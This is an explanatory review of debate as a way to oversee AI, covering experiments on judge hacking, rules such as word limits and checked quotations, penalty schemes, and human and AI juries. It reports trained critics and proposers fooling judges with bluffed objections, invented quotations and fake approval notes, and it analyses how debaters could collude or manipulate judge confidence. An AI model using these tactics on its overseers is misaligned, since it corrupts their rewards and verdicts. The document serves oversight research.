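The researchers tried some simpler remedies that failed. First, they dropped the critic and showed the judge two of the proposer's solutions side by side, hoping a correct one would expose a wrong one. The proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. They also made the proposer write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the format, perhaps because formatting took effort the model needed for the mathematics. In preliminary debates that allowed draws, the proposer did no better than without an opponent.

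### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

In both the Qwen team's and Google DeepMind's experiments, a critic helped the proposer when the judge was weak enough to need help, and the critic learned to exploit the judge. Yet the Qwen team stressed that debate training made judge hacking worse, while DeepMind stressed that it reduced it. The teams also focused on different players. DeepMind mainly asked whether the proposer would fool the judge, while the Qwen team found that the critic did.

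*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes much of the remaining difference to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH, and the team limited each of its outputs to 768 tokens (word fragments), apparently to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning to fit familiar solutions within that limit. The DeepMind model had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticise solutions.

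I suspect the limits on critics matter at least as much. A 768-token critique can exceed 500 words, several times DeepMind's limit. When DeepMind removed its limit, with the same models and the same kind of problems, its critics came to dominate too. Speaking last probably helped the Qwen critic, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment.

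Without limits, DeepMind's proposer got worse, whereas the Qwen proposer kept improving despite its harsh critic. A likely reason is that DeepMind's critic won nearly every debate, so right and wrong solutions earned almost the same reward. The Qwen judge may still have favoured correct solutions enough to be useful. This is only a guess, because neither team tested the differences between the two set-ups one at a time.

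### Does the critic need training?

If training teaches critics to bluff, a developer could leave the critic untrained. But DeepMind found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found little sign of this in experiments that imitate training without changing the model.

Its method is called best-of-N selection. For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. A weaker judge gave each result a probability that the solution was correct. To imitate a proposer trained to win, the researchers drew n solutions at random, allowing repeats, and kept the one with the best score. The chance of picking the solution ranked r-th from the bottom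 out of N is

(r/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers could select critiques in the same way, favouring those that damaged the proposer most. This let them vary the pressure on each player separately.

The experiments used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further. A reply also helped on the puzzles but hurt on the proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate beat giving the proposer more room to think, so the benefit didn't come only from extra text.

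Selecting the most damaging critiques, however, made almost no difference on average. It helped on some questions where a good critic could work out a counterexample. In one programming problem, the proposer guessed a formula for the average number of random steps it takes to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. One critic also calculated 6 and called the match accidental, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4 and said this disproved the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

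The true value is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour. Each two-step trip from there through the centre has an even chance of reaching the other, so it takes two trips on average, and the expected total is 1 + 2 × 2 steps. The judge was right to reject the formula, but was persuaded by a number that was also wrong. Selecting critiques that win does not necessarily select true ones, even when the critic is arguing for the correct side.

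Selection also can't show every effect of training. It picks from statements the model already makes, one question at a time, so it can't produce a habit that works on every question. DeepMind's results suggest that judge hacking consists largely of such habits. Arcadia acknowledges this limitation and says its samples are too small to show whether training the critic helps, does nothing or does harm.

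### When a judge can use a critic

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with five pairs of untrained models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which weights its performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, and checked transcripts of right verdicts to see whether the judge had verified the answer for itself.

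| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge verified: consultancy | Judge verified: debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate mostly helped these judges reject wrong answers. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The first figure fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt, so it is sensitive to wording. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, especially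 as the successful pairs were the most capable. Carro and colleagues likewise found that weaker AI judges, unlike people, did not correct their judgments through debate.

These critics had not been trained to win, and they erred mostly by approving wrong answers, not by inventing flaws. That may be why the proposer's replies made no difference in this study, although they helped DeepMind's weakened judge. Replies are most valuable against a critic that has learned to bluff. A judge that repeats the critic's claims without checking them would also reward bluffing during training, so it makes sense to test the judge for this before training begins.

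### Questions without checkable answers

Mathematics is convenient for these experiments because researchers can measure what the judge gets wrong. Debate is meant for tasks where they can't, such as assessing a research plan, weighing conflicting values or summarising a very long document. On such tasks, the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. In a mathematics debate, even a weak judge can often redo a calculation that the critic disputes, but there may be no similar way to check whether an experiment is worth running.

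Scoring by final answers also makes mathematics a poor test of one of debate's main attractions, that the judge need only examine a single disputed step. DeepMind told its judge to decide whether the final answer was correct. Even if the critic exposes a flawed step, the answer may still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself to be sure. Under this scoring, a proposer who reaches the right answer by bad reasoning should win the debate and get full credit, even if the critic correctly identifies the flaw.

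Perhaps the hardest problem is knowing whether training has gone wrong. The Qwen and DeepMind teams discovered the judge hacking by comparing verdicts with known answers, and DeepMind could see that its word limits worked because accuracy stopped collapsing. Without known answers, a developer would see only the reward, which rises whether the proposer is improving or fooling the judge. The DeepMind researchers suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, in place of known answers. That would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not tricks that exploit a weakness both models share.

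## Rules aimed at the judge's biases: turn order, checked quotations, penalties and juries

Word limits stopped Google DeepMind's AI critics from exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Other rules target biases such as trusting whoever spoke last or believing evidence that only the debaters have seen. Most of these rules are easy to apply, but each one gives a dishonest debater something new to exploit.

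### Speaking at the same time

The simplest remedy for the advantage of speaking last is to have both debaters write at the same time. In the debates that Carro and colleagues showed their judges, each side wrote three statements of up to 100 words and could see only the earlier rounds while writing. Michael and colleagues required simultaneous writing only for the opening statements. After that the debaters took turns, but the judge saw neither statement until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

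One of two simultaneous statements still has to come first on the page, so Carro and colleagues made two versions of each debate, one in each order. Suppose judges would pick the honest side 55% of the time if order didn't matter, and that coming first adds 10 percentage points. The honest side then wins 65% of the time in one version and 45% in the other. The average is still 55%, so a reward averaged over both versions favours honesty. This works whichever position helps, which matters because the detective study by Liu and colleagues and earlier work found opposite effects.

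Each verdict is still biased. Someone who uses debate to check one answer has to read both versions and decide what to do if the verdicts disagree. The method also requires the debaters to make their statements simultaneously, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the argument it answers. If they take turns, the developer has to run a second debate.

Simultaneous final statements prevent either side from having the last word, but they leave two statements unanswered instead of one. Both debaters can make their boldest claims there, which hurts the honest debater more because its main advantage is being able to refute lies. Simultaneous statements also wouldn't stop the critic that called a solution correct in its first turn and condemned it in its last. The proposer would have seen only the agreement when it wrote its final statement, so it couldn't answer the accusation. Banning new points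 in the final statement would help if the judge could reliably tell them from old ones.

### Quotations checked against a source

A judge who can't see the evidence may believe whichever debater describes it more confidently. Michael and colleagues dealt with this by checking quotations. Their debaters had read a science-fiction story, which averaged about 27,700 characters, and the judge had not. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word, and listed them in the order they appeared in the story. Together, the two debaters could reveal about 1.8% of the story per round.

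Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. The researchers suggest that the model wasn't yet skilled enough at deceiving or arguing, or that they hadn't worked hard enough on its prompt.

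In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a similar result with AI debaters on questions from the same collection. Human judges gave 953 verdicts and were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most mistakes in debates happened because the honest debater chose poor quotations, while those in consultancies usually happened because the judge failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant.

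These figures don't measure the effect of checking quotations. Michael and colleagues let their consultants use checked quotations too, with twice the space, so their ten-point gap reflects the value of having an opponent.

Checking quotations also creates a new way to mislead. The yellow highlighting guarantees only that the words are in the story. A debater can quote a character's lie, or a suspicion that turns out on the next page to be wrong, and the highlighting makes it look more reliable than a plain assertion. The opponent has to find the passage that corrects it and fit it into 250 characters. Honest debaters in both studies often failed to use the best evidence, so they can't always be relied on to make that correction.

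### Judges who ask questions and decide when to stop

A fixed number of rounds can leave a judge confused about something that one more answer would clear up. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge opened each round with up to 750 characters of questions or comments and gave a probability for each answer. The judge could then stop or pay a small penalty for another round. The judge's score was

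log<sub>2</sub> p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. Each debater scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its own answer. Debaters paid nothing for length, because a charge would have encouraged a debater who expected to lose to do so quickly.

The penalty was small, at 0.05 per round. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure expects a score of −0.47 before the penalty, so a round that settled the question would improve that score by about nine times the penalty. The improvement falls below the penalty only when the judge is more than about 99.4% sure. Yet in a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind, when neither debater could respond to the new reasoning.

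Overconfidence could explain this. The judges were fairly well calibrated overall but too confident when they felt very sure. A judge who feels 99% sure thinks it can gain at most 0.08 by continuing. If such judges are right only 90% of the time, their real expected score is −0.68, and they should have kept asking.

A dishonest debater should therefore try to make the judge feel certain early. The rules made this easier because both debaters could see the judge's probabilities and so knew when the judge was close to stopping. They could also tell from the judge's questions which arguments were working. A possible fix is to require another round whenever the judge changes sides.

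The opposite tactic is to make the question look hopeless. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, asks whether people can learn how much time a choice deserves. It notes that very hard choices should take as little time as very easy ones, since further thought would gain little. A judge who follows this advice on a question that looks hopeless may stop at 50%. Under the scoring rule above, the losing debater then gets −1 instead of the −3.3 it would get from a judge who is 90% sure of the other side.

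### Debates with no hidden text

In both studies the judge learned something from every quotation, because only the debaters had the story. Debaters arguing about a research plan or a mathematical proof usually have no such hidden text to quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with a judge who answers the question directly. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate without hidden information offered little benefit over answering directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

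Carro and colleagues also found mixed results when AI models judged debates about scientific facts without any hidden text. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. That would explain why people, who knew little about these subjects, gained more than most of the models.

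When a debate has no source text, a judge can check quotations only against the transcript, but this is still useful. The critic that faced DeepMind's weakened judge invented quotations from the proposer's solution, and a simple program could have caught them by searching the solution for the quoted words. The critic could respond by paraphrasing the solution unfairly, which such a search would not detect.

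### Making a false objection expensive

Untrained critics seldom invent flaws. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the rate of fabricated objections was 0.8–1.7% on visual puzzles and 3.0–10.7% on programming problems. Training critics with a reward that never favours agreement makes fabricated objections far more common. One proposed remedy is to penalise the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection was spurious.

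The size of the penalty determines when the critic should concede. Suppose the critic scores 1 if the judge upholds its objection, loses L if the judge finds it spurious, and gets 0 for conceding. If the judge upholds the objection with probability p, the critic's expected score from making it is p − (1 − p)L. The critic should concede whenever this is negative. The probabilities below are invented.

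| Critic's situation | Chance that the judge upholds the objection | No penalty | L = 3 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw, easy to explain | 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Real flaw, hard to explain | 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| No flaw, careful judge | 20% | +0.2 | −2.2 | −3.8 |
| No flaw, gullible judge | 80% | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Without a penalty, the critic should always object. A penalty of 3 stops the critic from bluffing in front of a careful judge but not a gullible one, while a penalty of 5 stops it with both. But either penalty also stops the critic from pointing out a real flaw that is hard to explain.

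In general, if the judge upholds true objections with probability t and false ones with probability f, the penalty has to satisfy

f/(1 − f) < L < t/(1 − t).

With the careful judge, any penalty between 0.25 and 1.5 stops bluffs while still letting the critic object to both kinds of real flaw. With the gullible judge, only a penalty above 4 stops bluffs, but a critic with a hard-to-explain flaw will object only if the penalty is below 1.5, so no single penalty does both. If the judge is as likely to uphold a false objection as a true one, no penalty can deter false objections without also deterring true ones. A developer would also have to keep adjusting the penalty, because f rises as the critic learns to bluff.

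To concede at the right moment, a critic must also be able to estimate its chances of winning. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that language models are overconfident about winning, even when they debate copies of themselves and the true chance must be 50%. An overconfident critic would object too often at first, though training on the penalties should partly correct this.

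The rules must also specify whether the proposer receives the critic's penalty. If it does, the game stays zero-sum, but the proposer gains by provoking objections. It could write a correct solution that looks wrong at one step and collect L when the critic attacks it. If nobody receives the penalty, the proposer has less reason to set traps, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

### Payoffs that are not zero-sum

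In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes a scheme in which a debater gains 1 point for a refutation and loses 2 for being refuted. The scoring is deliberately not zero-sum, so that a beaten debater will concede.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), by Kovarik and Carey, warns that once the rewards are no longer zero-sum, debaters can gain by cooperating at the expense of accuracy, on the understanding that neither will expose the other. Under Demski's payoffs, a debater gains 1 point for exposing a lie and loses 2 for having a lie exposed. Suppose each debater has told one lie. If one exposes the other and the opponent then does the same, both end up with −1, whereas both would have had 0 if they had kept quiet.

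Each debater still has a reason to break such a truce, because the first to speak gains a point and the other may not have a chance to reply before the debate ends. Ordinary training also rewards each copy for its own score, which makes cooperation harder to learn. But two copies of one model can predict each other unusually well, and debates with several turns give each copy a chance to retaliate if the other breaks the truce. Kovarik and Carey warn that other payoffs carry the same risk, such as rewarding both debaters when both answers look good or punishing both when the debate is inconclusive. In a strictly zero-sum game, the debaters can't both gain from silence.

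### Judging checklists

A checklist sets out what the judge should count and ignore. DeepMind's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* were close to a checklist. The judge of the unopposed proposer had to look only at the original solution and disregard persuasive language. It also had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the proposer might cite results that don't exist.

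This judge still accepted solutions with fake notes of approval, so telling a model to ignore persuasion wasn't enough. The list of instructions may have prevented other tricks, but the researchers didn't compare judges with and without it. The rule about outside results also leaves the judge to decide which results count as advanced, so the judge may reject a correct solution that cites a real theorem, and a critic could learn to call every cited theorem advanced.

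*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* gave its debaters a longer list of rules, adapted to competitive debating. An unanswered argument counted as conceded, a late reply to an early argument counted for less, and debaters lost credibility if they contradicted themselves. The last two rules should weaken the critic that agrees first and attacks at the end. AI models judged 60 debates, but there were no known answers to check the verdicts against, and the paper's main findings didn't rely on those verdicts.

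Checklists for judges are untested in AI debate. A proper test would run the same debates with and without a checklist, on questions with known answers, and train debaters against both kinds of judge. Some checklist items already look risky. For example, if the judge must count every unanswered argument as conceded, a debater can fit five bad objections of 15 words each into a 100-word statement. An opponent with the same limit who needs 30 words to answer each objection can answer only three, and the judge has to treat the other two as true.

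### Why a jury fails when its members share an error

Another approach is to keep the debate rules unchanged and use several judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They propose juries of diverse judges as a possible defence, and they warn that a larger panel won't help if most of its members share a bias.

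Suppose three judges are each wrong in 20% of debates. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 10%. Now suppose half of each judge's errors come from a shared bias that fools all three in the same 10% of debates, and the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong in about 13%, and adding more judges with the same bias can't bring this below 10%. A debater trained to win would make this worse, because it would try to trigger the bias in every debate.

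*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for this. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

ε(1 − ε)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If each judge errs with probability ε = 0.2, a single judge's verdict has a variance of 0.16. Averaging the verdicts of seven independent judges reduces it to 0.023. If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.5, seven judges reduce it only to 0.091, and seven hundred only to 0.080. If ρ is 1, adding judges doesn't reduce the variance at all.

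The same study tested whether juries of small language models are better than single models at deciding whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of ten three-member juries, drawn from the top five judges, reached 89.61% with three times the computation. The strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. When judges debated each other, no panel beat its strongest member.

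*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) suggests that pooling verdicts can replace some of what an opponent does. It revisited the 2018 experiment in which a classifier judges an image from a few revealed parts. With the judge held fixed, a more capable consultant made the verdicts less accurate, while debate kept accuracy steady. But debate did barely better than pooling the same judge's verdicts over randomly chosen parts of the image. The opponent seemed mainly to make the judge harder to exploit, and to provide little of the benefit that complexity theory predicts.

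A stronger panel could also help set the quota in Irving's protocol from *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, where one debater may overrule a small share of the human answers. On some questions, a team with more expertise and time will give better answers than an ordinary judge, so comparing their answers shows how often the ordinary judge is wrong. The comparison has to use questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, which a developer can take from their debates. It won't reveal errors that the experts share with the judge.

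### Testing juries of people

Carro and colleagues tested juries directly. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, black-hole images and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. People who believed that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft were more likely to choose the false statement. About half the participants started with a false general belief of this kind.

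Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements. The result for single judges comes from 92 of the study's 507 participants. Nineteen of those 92 changed from wrong to right, and four changed from right to wrong.

The researchers afterwards formed 72 voting groups of three people who had read the same debate, using the verdicts each person had given before any discussion. In the weighted vote, more confident people's verdicts counted for more.

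| Who judged | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Three people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People who then talked in a group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who then talked with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The first three improvements are statistically significant, but the last two rows show no significant improvement. The 216 people in the voting groups improved by 13 points individually, while the groups improved by 19, so voting added about 6 points. Still, the final gap between weighted juries and single judges is 7.7 points, about the size of its standard error. Weighting votes by confidence changed the result in favour of the truth in a net two of the 72 groups.

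Shared beliefs limited the juries' accuracy, as the theory predicts. When most members started with the correct general belief, the weighted vote chose the correct statement 86.1% of the time after the debate. When most started with the false one, it did so 44.4% of the time after the debate, up from 19.4% before it.

Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy here. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, but 74.0% of those at least 75% confident were right. However, a debater can raise confidence without telling the truth. In the consultancy sessions, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell slightly. A debater trained against a jury weighted by confidence would therefore have a reason to make a few jurors very sure of a false answer. UK AISI also raises the option of giving less weight to people whose past confidence has been a poor guide to accuracy.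 That should be harder to exploit, because a juror's weight would then depend on earlier questions, not on how the current debate made them feel.

### Juries of AI models

The AI juries had three or seven members. The researchers gave each member a true or false general belief in its instructions, so that one side led by a single vote. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels mixed five models with different personas.

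No method of combining verdicts produced a significant overall gain. Accuracy went from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting by three copies, and seven copies were not reliably better than three. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but they had been right 61.3% of the time beforehand, so half of the gain only recovered accuracy they had lost while reading the debate.

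In uniform panels, the minority tended to give in whether or not it was right. With three members and no need for consensus, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, against 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of the minority gave way. Judges in a correct minority gave up more often than judges in a mistaken one:

| Panel | Correct minority gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority adopted the right answer |
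|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the three-member uniform panels, the correct minority gave way more often even though it was the more confident of the two. If false positions are more persuasive in such panels, that would undermine the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. However, the evidence is weak, because the difference in these panels was not statistically significant in an analysis that took confidence into account. The difference may also come from the instructions, since a model told to hold a false belief may stick to it more firmly than a model told to hold a true one. The reversal in diverse panels is clear only with seven judges.

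The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't say which kind of diversity helped. They also didn't test voting in diverse panels, the setup closest to the defence that Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose. A diverse jury would make a trained debater's task harder, because a trick that fools one member might not work on the others, but the debater needs only a majority. With three jurors, it can target two with different weaknesses by using one tactic for each, and a 100-word limit may leave room for both.
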